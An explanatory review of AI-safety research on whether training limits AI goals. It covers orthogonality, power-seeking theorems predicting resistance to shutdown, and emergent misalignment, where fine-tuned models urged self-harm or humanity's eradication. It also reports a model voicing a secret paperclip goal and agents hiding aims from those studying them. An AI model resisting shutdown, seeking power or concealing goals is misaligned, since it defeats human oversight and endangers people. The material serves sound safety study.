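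A comment on the essay mentions a small case in which counting would have been a poor guide. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, but it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, although countless other wrong goals still fitted the data. Counting arguments give a reason not to assume that training produces the intended goal, but they don't show how often it fails, so they don't establish the second claim that the unconstrained premise needs. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that goals may generalise wrongly to some degree in new surroundings. The degree matters, because counting wrong goals gives a near miss the same weight as a paperclip maximiser.

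### How much of the design space will anyone reach?

Developers start from models and methods that already work rather than picking at random from all possible designs, so what they can easily build next depends on what they built before. Each attempt at the frontier also takes so much computing power that the world has only enough to try a tiny fraction of the possible systems. The first superintelligence is therefore likely to be a recognisable descendant of models such as Claude and ChatGPT. If it has coherent goals, they will come from a version of today's training, whether or not its developers intended them.

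Falling costs will let many more people afford a model of any given ability, which could widen the range of designs. But the best model of the day will still cost far more than its weaker competitors, perhaps ten times as much as the tenth best. Developers just behind the leaders tend to copy their methods or train on the outputs of their models, so they build similar systems. A weaker system with strange goals would have to take control of a world that already contained stronger ones.

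This argument is a better guide to the near future than counting goals, because it starts from how companies build AI. It implies that the next few generations of models are unlikely to include a paperclip maximiser, but not that they will be safe. A small part of the design space can still contain many harmful goals, and the points about cost would hold equally if present methods tended to produce such goals. The proof by Marklund and colleagues gives reason to think they might. Models may also share faults because of their common descent. If ten companies use similar data and methods, a failure at one is a reason to worry about the others.

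The kinds of AI that developers build may also change. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 post by the researcher Alex Turner, expects later systems to resemble AlphaGo, which combined learned habits with a search for the moves most likely to win. The commenter thinks most of the danger lies in systems that search directly for high reward, rather than in larger versions of models that generate text. AI systems that do AI research could also make unfamiliar designs much cheaper to try.

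People might also leave the corner without training a new frontier model, because anyone can write new instructions and software for an existing one. If people released large numbers of agents that copy themselves, keep learning and compete for money or computing power, the agents that cared about little except spreading would probably win, even if no developer had wanted that goal. The cost of training would not prevent this, because the competition would act on instructions and memories, which cost almost nothing to change. How reliable the argument is therefore depends on what people do with models after training, as well as on how many companies can afford to train them.

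### Would a more intelligent system choose better goals?

Some philosophers think that intelligence itself limits goals. The standard argument that AI threatens human existence has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both premises, but only if each uses a different meaning of "intelligence". They argue that escaping human control would take general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find good means to a given end and doesn't include questioning that end. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence,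 the conclusion that AI threatens human existence doesn't follow from them.

Müller and Cannon's example is a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent with money from a bank robbery. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think so far outside the game would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second. They accept that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could still cause great damage. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argued that the standard argument survives their objection.

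In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung answers that being able to have a thought is different from having a reason to act on it. A superintelligence, Dung argues, might be the world's best writer of ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It could consider giving up that goal, but it would judge the change by its current goal, and giving up paperclips would lead to fewer paperclips. Humans do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be more like the drives to eat and breathe, which we don't reason our way out of, and that AI may in any case differ from us in this respect.

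Dung is right that reflection needs some standard to work with, and that intelligence alone doesn't supply a moral one. But this reply is most convincing for a system with one final goal that governs everything else. A system with many loosely connected aims could use some of them to criticise others, which is roughly what people do when they change their minds about how to live. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that training will produce one kind of system rather than the other, so the dispute about reflection depends on what training does.

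In 2018, Häggström set out a more ambitious argument that a superintelligence must be moral. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would discover them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. If so, it seems the superintelligence would be motivated to act well. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65% accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

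Dung thinks the argument misreads this last view, which is about when we should call something a sincere moral judgement. If a superintelligence said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a philosopher who holds the view would say that it had never really judged killing to be wrong. Dung remarks that this is not comforting. The machine behaves the same way whatever we call its statements, so planners can't rely on the argument.

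According to Dung, evidence that a system needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities would undermine the orthogonality thesis. Current reinforcement learning provides evidence against such a requirement. Developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, provided it doesn't come too rarely, and game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because doing so collected points. This treats a system's goal as a summary of its behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about anything the system represents internally. The evidence also comes from narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that sensitivity to moral features and to other features of the world may develop together, so that removing one would damage the other.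 If he is right, minds without morality might still be possible but hard to produce through learning.

### Arguments from evolution

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in April 2026, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, but denies that a system that repeatedly improves itself would keep a crude goal left over from its training. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep a stable idea of what a paperclip is while its understanding of physics changed completely. It would also have to refuse improvements to itself that weakened the goal, while holding off rivals not limited in these ways. The essay predicts that the winners will be systems that value intelligence and further options for their own sake. An older post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an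 AI its first goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stand for a while, but the slightest disturbance will eventually tip it over.

The idea that some goals take more effort to pursue than others is sensible, but the essay doesn't measure the difference. A paperclip maximiser could also seek intelligence as a means to its goal, as the idea of instrumental convergence suggests, and the extra effort of remembering what a paperclip is might be trivial for a superintelligence. The strongest objection, according to the essay, is that one system might win early and permanently, defeating every rival before competition had time to change its goals. The essay's reply is that staying in control would itself demand ever more intelligence, but the system could use that intelligence to protect its original goal. A commenter doubted that selection favours intelligence at all, since ants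 do very well without much of it. And the selection that matters at present is by developers and customers, who choose models for their usefulness.

The essay lists observations that would count against its claim, such as capable models keeping their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world. If the claim is right, AI motives are more constrained than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but in a way that gives humans little reassurance. The author doesn't argue that peaceful coexistence is likely.

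Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also starts from evolution but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. Like Drexler, Heylighen traces the drive to survive to natural selection and thinks that language models lack it. They take their goals from users' prompts and absorb human values, along with human knowledge, from their training text. According to Heylighen, a model asked for a better paperclip factory would never produce a plan that uses human flesh as raw material, because such a plan is too alien to that text. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes the related claim that the thesis is strong for a system's final goal but weak for how the system pursues it.

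Heylighen also argues that intelligence can't work without a rich set of values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent that judged every sequence by a single final goal would never make a move. To act, an agent needs to know in advance what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks this knowledge comes from having many values that sometimes conflict.

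Chess and Go show that the conclusion doesn't follow, although the arithmetic is correct. Programs now play both games better than any human while pursuing the single goal of winning. They have learned which positions are promising, so they don't examine every sequence of moves. A fixed final goal can therefore work well with learned shortcuts, at least in a game with clear rules.

The claim about absorbed values is more plausible, because it describes something that training does. But human writing also contains fraud, revenge and war, so a model learns how other people write as well as how decent people do. The claim also fits pretraining better than later reinforcement learning, which rewards results. An agent working on a long task may find steps towards those results that no human author described. Learning from human text did not prevent the OpenAI model from failing in new ways on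 long tasks.

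## Would AIs with different goals behave alike?

Some of a future AI's behaviour may be predictable even if nobody can tell what it will want. Someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to build a casino both need money, and both need to stay alive until the job is done. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI agents with very different final goals will likewise tend to seek the same means. Bostrom lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

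Instrumental convergence is a claim of constraint, because it predicts what a system will do without knowing its final goals. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats an AI's final goals as open but predicts that its instrumental goals will coincide with those of many other agents. The standard argument for fearing superintelligence depends on both ideas, so people who accept it, including MIRI, don't think a superintelligence's behaviour is wholly open. Arguments against instrumental convergence make superintelligence look less threatening, but if they are right, a system with unknown goals is also harder to predict.

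### Stopping or continuing

The best-known mathematical support for convergence comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small example contains the core of their argument. An agent may stop, which leads to one outcome, or continue and then choose freely among three others. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw the value it places on each outcome independently from the same distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the one it values most. It can reach three of them only by continuing, so continuing is the best choice with probability 3/4. With n later outcomes, the probability is

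n / (n + 1)

which comes to 99% for 99 outcomes. If "stop" means that someone switches the agent off, most goals give it a reason to avoid this, even though hardly any of them mention survival.

Turner and colleagues' result doesn't require the values to be independent. Any four different values, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 10 on an outcome that the agent can reach only by continuing. In outline, the general theorem works the same way. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then any goal that favours the smaller set has a counterpart, with the values of matching outcomes swapped, that favours the larger one. So among all the reshuffled versions of a goal, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the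 player on contact. Death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run patterns of play within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

The result doesn't follow simply from how Turner and colleagues define power, which is the average, over possible goals, of the best an agent could do from its position. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best move for only a third of goals.

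The 3/4 in the stop-or-continue example depends on the agent always making the best choice for its goal, and on that goal being equally likely to favour any outcome. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that designers try to specify good goals rather than random ones. Design could undo the result. If training makes stopping on request the most valuable outcome for 90% of the systems it produces, at most 10% of them have a reason to continue, however many later outcomes there are. The tendency also disappears if the agent cares only about its next step, because it then gains nothing from later options.

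The example also leaves out any loss from continuing. Suppose each outcome's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and continuing subtracts 0.25, perhaps because the agent has to fight someone who wants to switch it off. With three later outcomes, the chance that continuing is best falls from 75% to about 50%. Adding more outcomes can never raise it above 75%, because an agent that values stopping at more than 0.75 can't do better by continuing.

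If an AI system plans well over long periods and nobody has managed to shape its goals, it will probably resist shutdown when it has little to lose by resisting. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that such systems would also gather resources at everyone else's expense. They add that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### From useful to likely

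Bostrom argues that intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would help with most goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that this conclusion doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help most of us get what we want, but few of us try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up too much of our lives and would probably fail.

David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that AI systems will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad could use more money for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but don't necessarily wipe out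 every competitor, since they may care at least a little about people abroad. Heylighen likewise objects that convergence scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal. Wanting some power doesn't mean wanting all of it, so these objections are sound. But they are reassuring only to the extent that AI systems will have several aims, including some concern for people, and theorems about random goals can't show whether they will.

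Thorstad also objects to the theorem itself because its result depends on how we count outcomes. We could replace "stop" with Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave but where it can choose among many harmless mental activities, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offers 30 of these and the rest of the world offers three outcomes, Dreamland is best with probability 30/33, or about 91%. By this reasoning, developers could solve the shutdown problem by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is presumably because a sensible agent would see the 30 activities as much the same and value them alike. But in that case, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

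Bertrand's random chords raise the same problem, and it is a strong objection to using 3/4, or any number like it, as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the informal idea behind the theorem. The real-world outcomes that shutdown rules out differ from each other far more than dreams about sheep do, and an agent with unusual goals may well care about one of them.

Thorstad also doubts that reshuffled goals tell us anything about actual agents. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, so most ways of reshuffling that person's values favour a crime. We don't conclude that the lady was in danger, because neither people nor AI systems get their values by shuffling. The same objection was made earlier to counting goals.

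### What remains if goals are random

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects, and asks what would follow if a superintelligence's desires were a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, the agent would be equally likely to prefer either. With n acts, each would have at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one the agent most prefers, which means at least 25% for three acts.

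Some biases do appear in larger decisions. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble over many outcomes tends to average out to a middling value, while a sure outcome is more often very good or very bad, and an act usually has to be very good to be better than all the others. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the most predictable act is best about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. The agent also leans towards acts that leave it more choices later, as in the stop-or-continue example.

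Finally, it is more likely to keep its own desires than to change them. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it is certain to choose the first prize. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes, and changing them leaves one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping them is best with probability 2/3.

None of this amounts to a drive to survive or gather resources. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette opens up more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. A bias towards an act also doesn't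 make the act likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

Of the goals on Bostrom's list, keeping one's current goals holds up best, but even that is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent can also benefit from changing them. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions an agent that might alter its goals so that it always honours contracts, which would make others more willing to deal with it. An analyst who knew nothing about a system's goals could still expect it, other things being equal, to keep its options open and preserve its desires. That expectation is useful when designing a retraining procedure, but it is much weaker than a prediction that the system will attack humanity.

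### Nearly absolute power

Christian Tarsney defends more of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and something more. If the position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1. With some idealisation, survival fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have followed its death. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it. In Gallow's roulette game, the safe option also ends the agent's choices, so the game is not a counterexample.

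Most real choices give up one kind of power to gain another, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving an equal chance of the other three. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 50% chance, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers the second, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3. To predict the choice, we have to know which kind of agent it is, which already requires information about its goals.

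Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is partly true but may have limited predictive use, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would be at least as well off as in any other position, so such power is attractive under almost any goal. The thesis predicts little when many strong agents keep each other in check and a grab for power would be risky and require large sacrifices. It is therefore most useful when one system is far ahead of all others, which is the situation people fear most. Analysts can judge how far to rely on the thesis by the gap between the leading system and its rivals, which is easier to observe than a machine's final goals.

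Tarsney leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and won't give way cannot all have such power. Tarsney also notes that the exact probabilities may not matter much for safety, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be reason enough to worry.

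### What any general agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning a set of predictions about what its actions will lead to. They also showed how to recover this model from the agent's choices between goals that can't both be achieved. Suppose a door sometimes jams, and a robot must commit to one of two results, either that the door opens at most 60 times in 100 tries or that it opens more often. A competent robot picks the likelier result. We can find out roughly how often it expects the door to open by moving the threshold until the robot switches its choice.

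The better the agent, the more accurate the recovered model. Let p be the true probability that an action has a given result, n the longest sequence of sub-goals that the agent can handle, and δ the largest share by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect one and can handle 101 sub-goals, the estimate recovered from it for an event with a 50% chance is off by at most about 7.5 percentage points. If it can handle 10,001 sub-goals, the error is below one point. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their true chance. When the true chance is 0.1%, the estimate from the agent that handles 101 sub-goals could be off by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true figure. An agent can therefore be very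 competent and still have a poor estimate of how likely rare accidents are.

The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world. Neither the result nor the tendency that Turner and colleagues found applies to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Some developers already use the result to guide design. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general agents need world models, and aims to build a language model that simulates agents' environments.

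We can predict from this that an AI that can carry out long and varied projects will have fairly accurate expectations about whatever those projects depend on. That will often include the people who supervise it, so a safety plan shouldn't rely on a very capable agent being ignorant of how its supervisors react. We can't learn an agent's goals from the theorem, and we need them as well as its world model to work out what it will do. The recovery method also assumes that the agent pursues the goals people give it, and an agent with hidden aims could make misleading choices.

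Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, proposes a much longer list of necessary properties, with 23 constraints in eight groups, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. A property qualifies only if a system without it would fail at some substantial class of tasks and at least two independent research traditions support it. One of the 23 is symbol grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. Bakshi argues that a system without it could not be a witness or a party to a contract, because its words would not be connected to the world it shares with others. Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance in design nor scaling alone can produce general intelligence, and offers five predictions, each with a test that could refute it.

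The list is far weaker evidence than a proof. Bakshi calls its entries candidates, examines only six in depth, and acknowledges that humans are the only example of general intelligence available for study. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 already prove new theorems and translate very large programs, so either they have more of the 23 properties than Bakshi's argument suggests or such work requires fewer of them. If the list is right, an analyst could use it to predict where a system that lacks some property will fail, and to identify what a fully general system must be able to do, such as understand an agreement. The analyst could not use it to predict whether the system would keep that agreement.

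## What do today's models show about how training limits behaviour?

Whether an AI system would keep an agreement depends on its dispositions, which researchers can study by experiment. They can train a model in a known way, see how its behaviour changes and check whether other teams get the same result. If training did not limit behaviour, they would find no pattern.

### Characters learned from text

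The persona selection model is the most developed account of where a language model's dispositions come from. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, present it in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from pretraining, where much of the text is by or about people. To predict that text, a network has to predict what those people will say and do, so it learns to imitate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and the robots of science fiction. Post-training strengthens one of them, the Assistant, and refines its traits. On this account, a user who talks to Claude is dealing mainly with that character.

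The theory treats every training example as evidence about the Assistant, so training on an answer makes the network more likely to portray the sort of character who would give it. A strict version uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies each possible character's weight by the probability that the character would have produced the example. Suppose a malicious programmer starts with a hundredth of the weight of a conscientious one, but is twice as likely to write each insecure program in the training data. After seven programs, the odds in favour of the malicious programmer have risen from 1:100 to 128:100. Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes somewhat too far, partly because post-training also creates a few internal features that the base model lacked.

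Some evidence comes from odd side effects of training. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Researchers trained another model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. In a test of Claude Opus 4, researchers wrote the first words of its private reasoning, about not revealing a secret goal, and Claude continued by describing the goal as making paperclips. Its post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but Bostrom's example of an AI that makes paperclips is common in writing about dangerous AI.

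Measurements inside the networks also support the theory. Researchers can find directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice, and can strengthen a trait by adding its direction to that activity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions form early in pretraining and still work after post-training. But learning to represent a character isn't enough to make a model behave like it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested introducing the desired character from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the difference between the two models appeared only after post-training.

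If the theory is right, the motives of an AI assistant are far from open-ended, though they aren't necessarily good. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits that people recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and they expect researchers to be able to look for those traits inside the network. The theory also predicts the effects of particular training choices. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say that it doesn't know what they are, which is a lie, should produce a character who is more willing to lie in general. Training it to say that it can't reveal them should avoid this effect.

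### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from an accidental discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues. In 2025, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.) When they then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for humanity to be eradicated, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. They named the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means conduct that conflicts with what developers intend, usually because it is harmful.

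Comparisons with other training data suggest that the apparent intention behind the examples matters more than the code itself. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that secure code did not have the effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. Later work found that the effect also disappears if the requests openly ask for insecure code. The persona theory predicts this, because a programmer who slips flaws into a customer's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, while one who writes flawed code on request is only following instructions.

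Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in fields other than programming. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write right and wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any one field caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the right ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the network already represents.

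To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful of these is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

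The effect is less general than these results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, which also became misaligned, and on 12 open models, each trained twice with different random seeds. Only two of the 12, both very large, became misaligned both times. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

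They also found that, on average, models had learned 93% of the task of writing insecure code before they showed any misalignment. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill.

Researchers still disagree about which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were affected more, but Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. The average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, one of the smaller models. Both figures should be read with some caution, because Ministral also lost ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain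 mistakes, and the training method may not have reached much of Qwen's unusual architecture. Even among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed substantially in at least one of the eight behaviours.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, a difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good ones at first seemed to cure misalignment almost immediately.

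Even so, researchers can partly predict the damage from fine-tuning before it begins. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 822 test questions to models that had not yet been fine-tuned. They measured how far each model's internal activity on a question was from its average activity on the training data. The closer a question was to that average, the worse the models answered it after fine-tuning. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. They calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

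Li and colleagues think this counts against the persona theory. They argue that if fine-tuning had replaced the Assistant with an evil character, distance from the training data shouldn't matter, just as it didn't when they instructed a model to play such a character. The format of the data also made a large difference. Rewriting medical advice as computer code, for example, kept the content but greatly weakened the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report evidence for both sides. They traced the features that control misalignment in four open models to web pages about villains and domination. But fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

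An evil character that appears mainly in certain contexts would fit much of this evidence, so the two explanations may be more compatible than they seem. Under either one, how misconduct spreads depends on measurable facts about the model and its data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training leaves behaviour open-ended. But researchers discovered this pattern only after the effect had surprised them, and preventing the spread has also been difficult. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pretrained on more text about well-behaved AI were less misaligned at first, but narrow fine-tuning corrupted them as it did the others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but particular prompts, some of them harmless, could still trigger it.

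### Will heavier post-training break the pattern?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. If a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch between characters until it found one that a user liked. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it, so studying the characters would not reveal the goal.

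There is some evidence that a model's preferences extend beyond the Assistant character it plays. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in a user's voice, that promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to the rest of the network, or that the network itself now has preferences.

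Systems that learned Go from scratch show that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much longer post-training would give a language model more opportunity to develop its own goals, especially in work unlike anything in human writing, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful, though they did not measure this. They think it could plausibly remain as useful as it has been or become much less so. A planner can reasonably use the theory for today's assistants but should test it again whenever developers change their methods.

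### Similar answers from different models

If models from different companies behave alike, studying one will help researchers predict the others. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 is identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Average similarity between answers from a single model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by rival companies, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

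*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these figures exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 even between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some convergence remained. Neither team measured how similar human answers would be.

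Jiang and colleagues reported, as their main example, that models' metaphors about time fell into two groups, about rivers and about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found a different pattern when they collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. Different prompts also made answers more varied, so the similarity is partly a default that users can change.

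Models that use similar metaphors don't necessarily have similar motives. Shared habits matter more for security when they lead to shared mistakes, because companies increasingly use one model to check another, and a model is less likely to catch mistakes that it also makes.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether very capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They give a model the same task many times. Bias is the gap between its average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. In the simplest form of the calculation,

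error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where it is right on average and all its error comes from scatter.

Suppose an AI agent sets the daily dose of chlorine at a waterworks, where the right dose is 100 units. A small model gives 108 units on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from its average) of 6. Its squared bias is 64 and its variance is 36, so its error, the sum of the two, is 100, and its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 36%. A larger model averages 102 units with a standard deviation of 4. Its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 16, so its error is 20 and its incoherence is 80%. The larger model has less bias and less variance, but variance makes up most of its remaining error. An engineer who looked for a hidden motive behind one bad dose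 would probably be wasting time. Averaging four independent runs would help more, because it would cut the variance to 4 and the error to 8.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of these settings, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which explains part of this. But even on the same question, errors were less consistent in longer runs, although accuracy was about the same. Telling a model to use a larger reasoning budget usually made its errors slightly more consistent.

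Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

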